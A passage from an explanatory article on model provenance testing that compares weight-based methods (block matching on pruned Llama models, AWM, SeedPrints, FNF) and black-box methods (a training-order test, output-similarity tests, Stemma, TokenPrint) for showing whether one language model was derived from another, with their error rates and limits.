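OpenAI's GPT-2 has an older kind of MLP layer with no gate, so there is only one set of values to match. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a substitute gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model, for 30,000 steps, and compared the substitutes. The first-layer p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and its fine-tune GPT2_PMC, and 10⁻⁷⁵ for another derivative. Three independent pairs, two of which involved OpenAI's original GPT, gave 0.36, 0.48 and 0.77. This suggests that the method works on other architectures, although three pairs are too few to establish an error rate.

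DistilGPT2, a smaller model that Hugging Face distilled from GPT-2, gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶³. Zhu and colleagues label it as dependent without saying why. The likely reason is that it started with layers copied from GPT-2. Hugging Face gave DistilBERT a selection of its teacher's layers before distillation, and its code provides for the same with GPT-2. A student made this way starts as a pruned copy of its teacher, so it is a derived model, although distillation alone would not make it one.

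### Finding which layers came from where

The tester can also compare every block of one model with every block of another. Zhu and colleagues call this localised testing, and it can show which parts of a model its developer reused from another. Meta said it made Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. The 3B model has 28 blocks instead of 32, and its MLP layers have 8,192 hidden units each instead of 14,336.

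All 28 blocks of the 3B model matched blocks of the 8B model, in order, at a threshold of 10⁻⁴. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, which suggests that Meta removed every sixth block from the eleventh onwards. Comparing 32 blocks with 28 takes 896 tests. If the values behave like p-values, these tests would produce an average of about 0.09 matches by chance, so even one accidental match would be unlikely. The regular pattern is further evidence against chance, since accidental matches would be scattered.

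The matching also shows which hidden units Meta kept. In the first block, the units of the 3B model correspond to units spread across all 14,336 in the larger model, not just the first 8,192.

Zhu and colleagues did the same for several other pruned models, with thresholds ranging from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹⁰:

| Pruned model | Original | Blocks matched | Matching blocks in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
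| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | 28 of 28 | All except 11, 17, 23, 29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 |
| Minitron-4B-Depth (Nvidia) | Llama 3.1-8B | 16 of 16 | 1–15, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | 32 of 32 | All |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama-2-7B | 23 of 24 | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |

The 1B model shows that heavy pruning can hide a block's origin. From block 6 to block 21, Meta seems to have kept every third block. The test found no match for three of the 1B model's blocks, which came from blocks 24, 27 and 30 if Meta continued the pattern. Zhang and Goldstein, whose method compares embeddings and attention weights, still linked the two models as a whole, with a reported p-value of 10⁻⁶,⁹¹⁸. Their plots indicate that Meta kept about half of the channels.

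StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid whose developers took some layers from Mistral-7B and designed others themselves. Zhu and colleagues compared individual matrices in the two models using the weight-matching statistic from the exact test, not the matching test. In the first block, the values were 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention layer's query matrix and 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ for its value matrix, but 0.52 for the MLP layer's gate projection and 0.72 for its up projection. The embeddings also matched, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The simplest reading is that the developers reused the embeddings and at least some of the attention weights but not the MLP layer. The down projection's value of 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ doesn't fit this reading, but a copied MLP layer should match in all three of its matrices.

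### Parent, child or sibling

A positive result does not show which model came first, or whether either derives from the other. Comparing Llama 3.2-1B with Llama 3.2-3B gives a value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰, as low as a parent and child might give, although both descend from the 8B model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave reconstructing full family trees to future work.

Localised testing can hint at which model came from the other. If all of one model's blocks match a subset of another's, the first looks like a pruned version of the second. But developers also enlarge models by adding layers, and a 32-block model made by inserting four new blocks into a 28-block one could produce the same map as Llama 3.2-3B. Release dates, training logs or earlier checkpoints would be needed to tell which model came first.

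### Fingerprints since the Stanford tests

Several groups have since proposed other ways to compare models from their weights. One is *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes HuRef's lead author. AWM first matches the channels of the two models, using the embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies contain. It then compares the query and key matrices with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is unaffected by rotating or rescaling the matrices. The calculation takes under 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

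AWM has the strongest published results on heavy retraining. It separated all 60 related pairs in its test set from all 90 unrelated ones. One related pair was Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as Llemma was after Llama 2. That pair scored 135 standard deviations above the average for unrelated models. The lowest-scoring related pair, at 12 standard deviations, was Llama 3.2-1B and its 8B parent. Llama 3.2-1B was also the hardest model to map block by block. These scores are not p-values. Zeng and colleagues report perfect detection at a 1% false-positive rate, but 90 unrelated pairs are too few to measure a rate that low, because 1% of 90 is less than one pair.

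*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for traces of the random seed. The method feeds both models random inputs and finds the output dimensions that each model favours least. For the dimensions found in both models, it measures whether the two models' values rise and fall together across inputs, and compares the correlations with those of simulated random noise. The resulting p-value is valid only if independent models behave like noise.

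Their control for this is stricter than the OLMo experiment. They trained four small models on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed, and compared the starting version of one with the trained version of another. The p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.96, all above their threshold of 0.01. Retraining can bring the p-values for related models closer to that threshold, though. For Llama-2-7B, the p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ with Vicuna 1.5 but 0.002 with CodeLlama. In the version published in 2026, Tong and colleagues warn that testing fingerprints only on fine-tuned models may create a false sense of safety, because detection is much easier on those models.

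Both groups also retested the fingerprint behind the accusation against Huawei's Pangu model, and it did worse than it had on LeaFBench. In Zeng and colleagues' test, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, it detected 80% of upcycled models but only 30% of those with extensive further training. Tong and colleagues compared two small models that had been trained on the same web text from different random seeds, one of which had then been trained on children's stories. They found a correlation of 0.95. A similar training history can therefore produce a score as high as Pangu's without any copying, at least in small models.

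Other methods deliberately measure this kind of family resemblance. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculate the overall size of each weight matrix from its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They then correlate how this size changes from layer to layer in different models. Their score is meant to place models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, between unrelated models and models with a shared base. They criticise AWM for scoring same-series pairs as low as unrelated ones. For an independence test, a low score is correct if the developer trained each size from its own random weights.

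*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that are active together, then checks whether the groups in two models respond alike to the same text. FNF also links Qwen-3B with Qwen-7B. Its developers consider this a strength, but it would be a problem in a licence dispute, because a high score could mean either copied weights or a shared training recipe.

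| Method | What it compares | Heaviest retraining tested | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching test | MLP activations | Llemma, 700 billion tokens | Near-uniform values on 141 pairs |
| AWM | Embeddings, query and key weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 5.5 trillion tokens | No overlap with related pairs on 90 pairs |
| SeedPrints | Outputs on random inputs | CodeLlama, 500 billion tokens | P-value based on simulated noise |
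| FNF | Activity of groups of neurons | Llemma, 700 billion tokens | Similarity score only |

None of these methods shows the direction of descent, and none has a proven error rate like that of the exact weight test. They are also hard to rank against the Stanford tests, because none of the four later papers includes those tests in its main comparisons. CodeLlama is the closest thing to a common benchmark. When comparing it with Llama 2, the matching test returns the smallest value that numerical precision allows. AWM places CodeLlama about 250 standard deviations from unrelated models, and SeedPrints detects it only narrowly.

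## Can derivation be shown without the suspect model's weights?

The tests described so far need the weights of both models, but many companies offer a model only through a chat service or an API, an interface through which other programs send it text and receive its output. Anyone who suspects such a model of being derived from another can only query it or read text it has already produced. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an independence test for both situations, based on the order of the original model's training examples.

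### How the training-order test works

Language models give a higher probability to text from their training data, but the effect fades as they train on other text. A finished model therefore predicts examples from late in its training slightly better than those from early on. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new. A derived model should inherit the pattern, so the later an example appeared in the original model's training, the higher the probability the derived model should give it.

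The effect is weak for any single document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured it by re-running part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, using a coin flip to choose which document to include from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Training on a document once raised its probability on average, but rarely by enough to show that the model had trained on it. After the model's full official post-training, 89% of the effect remained. The training-order test combines many such weak signals.

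Let x₁, …, xₙ be a random sample of the original model's training examples, and t₁, …, tₙ their positions in the training order. The tester obtains the probability p_S(xᵢ) that the suspect model gives to each example and calculates Spearman's rank correlation r between log p_S(xᵢ) and tᵢ.

The resulting p-value is valid if the original's developer shuffled the data at random, which is common practice. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and the suspect may have trained on the same documents, but neither affects where the shuffle placed each document. If the suspect is independent of the original's training run, it would have assigned the same probabilities to the texts under any other order. The permutation argument behind the exact weight test therefore applies, with training examples in place of hidden units. If the developer trained in several phases with different data, the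 tester can use the order within one phase.

The conversion from r to t and then to a p-value is also the same, with n examples instead of h units. Even when Kuditipudi and colleagues tested each model on its own training data, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. For correlations this small, t is about r√n. If r is 0.01, then 10,000 examples give t of about 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence of derivation. With 100,000 examples, t is about 3.2 and p about 0.0008. With a million, t is about 10 and p about 10⁻²³.

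Most of the variation in p_S(xᵢ) comes from the texts, because a standard licence notice is much easier to predict than a poem. The tester can remove much of this variation with a reference model, which must be independent of the original's training run. The test then correlates tᵢ with log(p_S(xᵢ)/p_R(xᵢ)), where p_R(xᵢ) is the probability the reference model assigns to xᵢ.

The choice of reference model greatly affects the p-value. One experiment used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released along with its training data and the order in which that data was used. With 20 million tokens of training text, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with another 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on nearly the same data in a different order. A developer testing for copies of a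 commercial model may not have such a similar reference.

### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tunes of Pythia models and 12 models from the OLMo family, most of them fine-tunes. They used 100,000 training sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and between one and five million for OLMo. For 25 of the Pythia fine-tunes, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for at least one of the training orders they tried. Nine of the OLMo models had p-values below 10⁻¹³, and the other three were between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper's abstract counts six exceptions to the 10⁻⁸ threshold, but the detailed results contain seven.)

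The four Pythia exceptions were all fine-tunes of 1.4-billion-parameter models. One still had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the other three had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. Those three were much worse than their base models at predicting Pythia's training text. Their average loss was 4.5 to 5.6 per token, compared with about 3 for the base models, so they gave the correct next token a probability roughly 4 to 13 times lower. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a copier can escape detection this way only by seriously degrading the model. That is plausible for a general chatbot, but a specialised model, such as the finance model among these three, can get worse at general web text while still doing its own job well.

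The same experiment included a demanding check for false positives. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on a text collection called the Pile and another on a deduplicated copy, so the two sets learned from much the same text in different orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested each of the 29 fine-tunes against the order that its base model had not seen, and the lowest p-value was 0.014. In 29 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce a value that low about a third of the time.

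The test also exposed a probable labelling error. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its p-value was 0.91 for the order of that data and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original Pile. The second value is almost the same as for pythia-2.8b, which EleutherAI trained on the original Pile. Researchers often use these models to study how training works, so the mistake could affect their conclusions.

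Traces of the training data's order survive a lot of further training, at least when the new data resembles the old. The developers of OLMo continued training one model for 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and testing for the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version with 2.3 trillion further tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries. Larger models retained stronger traces.

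If an interface returns only text, not probabilities, the tester can give the suspect the beginning of a training example many times and count how often it produces the true next token. Even one attempt per example was enough for OLMo-7B, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ from three million examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test with 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

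A suspect can test positive without having inherited weights, because the null hypothesis is that it is independent of the original's training run, including the data order. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of different sizes from separate starting weights but on data in the same order, and those with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters all correlated strongly with that order. A new model trained on a published dataset in its published order could also test positive. In principle, so could a student model that learned only from the original's outputs, although Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test distillation.

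### When only text is available

Someone might use a copied model to write social media posts without letting anyone else query it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways to show derivation in this harder case.

One approach relies on models' tendency to repeat phrases from their training data, especially those seen most recently in training. The tester searches the training data for short sequences of up to eight tokens that also occur in the suspect text, counts the matches in each training batch, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. This needs no retraining, but Kuditipudi and colleagues say it needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, which looks optimistic given their own results. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million, about as much text as ten novels. After the model had trained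 for another 10% of its original steps, even 19.2 million tokens only brought the median down to 0.04. They suggest using the method to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from a model, since it cannot identify individual posts.

The other approach needs far less text. The developer goes back to a checkpoint saved late in training and repeats the last part several times, each time with the remaining data in a new random order. If the suspect text came from the original model, the original should give it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. The test statistic is

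z = (χ₀ − m) / s,

where χ₀ is the log-probability of the text under the original model, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities under the copies.

Kuditipudi and colleagues mostly tested this on models with three million parameters that they had trained on simple children's stories. Repeating the last 2% of training was enough to give p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens, or about 240 words. But the test lost its power once the copier had fine-tuned the model on just 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on, even with 32,000 tokens of text. Repeating more of the training made the test more robust but took more computation.

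The evidence is weaker for larger models. For OLMo 2, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing checkpoints whose developers had repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training in different orders. They generated text from one and used the other two for comparison. With 640 tokens, the median p-values were 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures treat z as a standard normal variable, which is badly wrong when s is estimated from only two models. Using a t distribution instead raises both medians above 0.1. An exact permutation test with three interchangeable models cannot give a p-value below 1/3, so a convincing result at this scale would require many more retrained copies.

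### Who holds the training order

Either version of the test requires a record of the original model's training data and its order. For most commercial models, only the developer has this record. In the Pangu dispute, for example, Alibaba could have tested Huawei's model against Qwen's training order, but the anonymous accusers could not.

If the developer wants outsiders to verify the result, it must also disclose at least part of the record. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that many developers would be reluctant to do this because of copyright liability and competition. They propose disclosing the order of only a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles in the training data. The p-value remains valid because a subset of shuffled data is still in random order, but a smaller sample gives the test less power.

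A dishonest developer who discloses the training order only after making an accusation could query the suspect model first, then invent an order that puts the documents that model predicts best at the end. A court or auditor would therefore need proof that the developer had fixed the order beforehand, such as a dated cryptographic commitment to the training log.

### Comparing outputs with those of other models

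Other black-box methods do not need the training order. They measure how similar two models' outputs are, but, as in the Pangu case, it is hard to know how similar unrelated models would be.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use other public models, called controls, as a baseline. The tester gives the suspect, the possible parent and the controls the same prompts, and counts how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The tester reports derivation only after rejecting all of these hypotheses, with a correction for multiple tests. On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the pairs the method flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs.

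Rejecting these hypotheses shows that the suspect resembles the possible parent more than it resembles any control, but it doesn't establish derivation. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data could cause a false positive, and Kuditipudi and colleagues produced one. Pythia-1.4b agreed with a counterpart trained independently on deduplicated data on 80% of prompts, but with one of its fine-tunes on only 77%. The closest control scored 65%, so the method would have given a p-value of 10⁻⁵ and wrongly classified the two independent models as related. Both models had trained on the Pile, the source of the prompts, so they probably agreed more often than they would have on the random prompts that Nikolić and colleagues recommend.

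*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect with a list of candidate parents at once. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant from the suspect. If the test rejects it, the tester moves the closest candidate into a "provenance set" and repeats the test on the rest until the test no longer rejects the hypothesis. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

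With enough prompts, the method guarantees a chosen probability, such as 95%, that the set contains every true source. This limits the chance of missing a parent but doesn't limit the chance of including an unrelated model. The proof defines the true sources as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect, so it assumes that similarity indicates descent. Qiu and colleagues note that the set may include other models from the true parent's family when their outputs are too similar to tell apart.

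Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value as a "non-infringement score". It averaged above 0.85 when the candidate list contained no ancestor of the suspect, and near zero when it contained one. But a high p-value is only a lack of evidence against the null hypothesis, and here it depends on which models are on the list. The suspects that the benchmark treated as clean were derived models whose parents Qiu and colleagues had left off the list.

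### Checking which model an interface serves

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the narrower question of whether an API serves the model its provider names. The null hypothesis is that the API and a trusted copy of the model have the same distribution of outputs. The tester samples several completions of each prompt from both and counts the positions where each pair of completions has the same token. If completions agree more within each source than between them, the distributions differ. Shuffling the completions between the sources gives a p-value.

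In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models failed this test, which cost less than $1 per endpoint. An endpoint can fail even if the provider has not substituted an unrelated model, because quantisation, watermarking and even light fine-tuning also change the output distribution. A model derived from Llama would therefore normally fail a comparison with Llama. Passing does not prove that the model is the right one either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial "shadow" APIs, found that one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones, but warned that the test covers only the prompts sampled.

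### Unusual answers and likely next words

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that a derived model has inherited. They give the source model thousands of multiple-choice questions and select 40 that it answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, even when the options are reordered. They also discard questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The score is the proportion of the source's wrong answers to the selected questions that the suspect repeats. Building the question set requires the source model's probabilities for each option, but the suspect only has to return text.

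On 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. It was also much less sensitive than the method of Nikolić and colleagues to how the tester queried the suspect. Zhang and colleagues reran that method on the same pairs and measured how often a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one. This happened 99% of the time when every model received plain text, but 56%, little better than chance, when each model received prompts in its recommended format. For Stemma, the figure was about 97% in both cases.

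Stemma does not test a null hypothesis of independence, so it produces a score rather than a p-value. Its benchmark usefully included separately trained Qwen models with similar recipes, but no models trained on identical data. Zhang and colleagues warn against using it as the only basis for an accusation. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they assume that the suspect's developer is not trying to evade the test.

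In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured directly how much shared training data affects this kind of comparison. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital, and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts. Their main version reads the tokens from a layer near the end of the model, which requires the weights, but the method also works with just the five most likely output tokens.

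Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, had an average TokenPrint similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tunes and their base models and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. The first two averages each come from only three pairs, but models that other organisations trained on the Pile also strongly resembled Pythia. Changing the order of the data made almost no difference to the similarity, so TokenPrint responds to the content of the training data, unlike the training-order test, which responds only to its order.

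TokenPrint is better suited to narrowing down a list of candidate base models. Wu and colleagues tried it on five models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The true base ranked in the top two of 33 candidates every time, but first only once. They also ran a significance test, but it tests whether models in the same family are more similar overall, so it gives no p-value for a particular pair.

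| Method | Null hypothesis | Access needed | Main result | Can similar training data cause a false accusation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-order test, with queries | Suspect is independent of the original's training run | Suspect's probabilities or text; original's training order | P-value at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes | No, if the developer shuffled the data |
| Training-order test, text only | Text is independent of the original's training run | Suspect's text; original's training order, plus a late checkpoint for retraining | Over a million tokens without retraining, a few hundred with it (small models) | No, but p-values from retraining are approximate |
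| Nikolić and colleagues | Suspect is no closer to the possible parent than to a control | Text from all models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Yes, as with two Pythia models |
| Model Equality Testing | API and trusted copy have the same outputs | Text from both | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed | Does not test derivation |
| Provable Model Provenance Set | All candidates are equally distant from the suspect | Text from all models | Both ancestors found in 96% of cases, among 50 candidates | Yes |
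| Stemma | None (similarity score) | Source's probabilities; suspect's text | 87.8% detection at 1% false positives | Possibly; not tested on identical data |
| TokenPrint | None for individual pairs | Each model's likeliest tokens, or its weights | True base in the top two for five of five models | Yes; shared data scores as high as fine-tuning |
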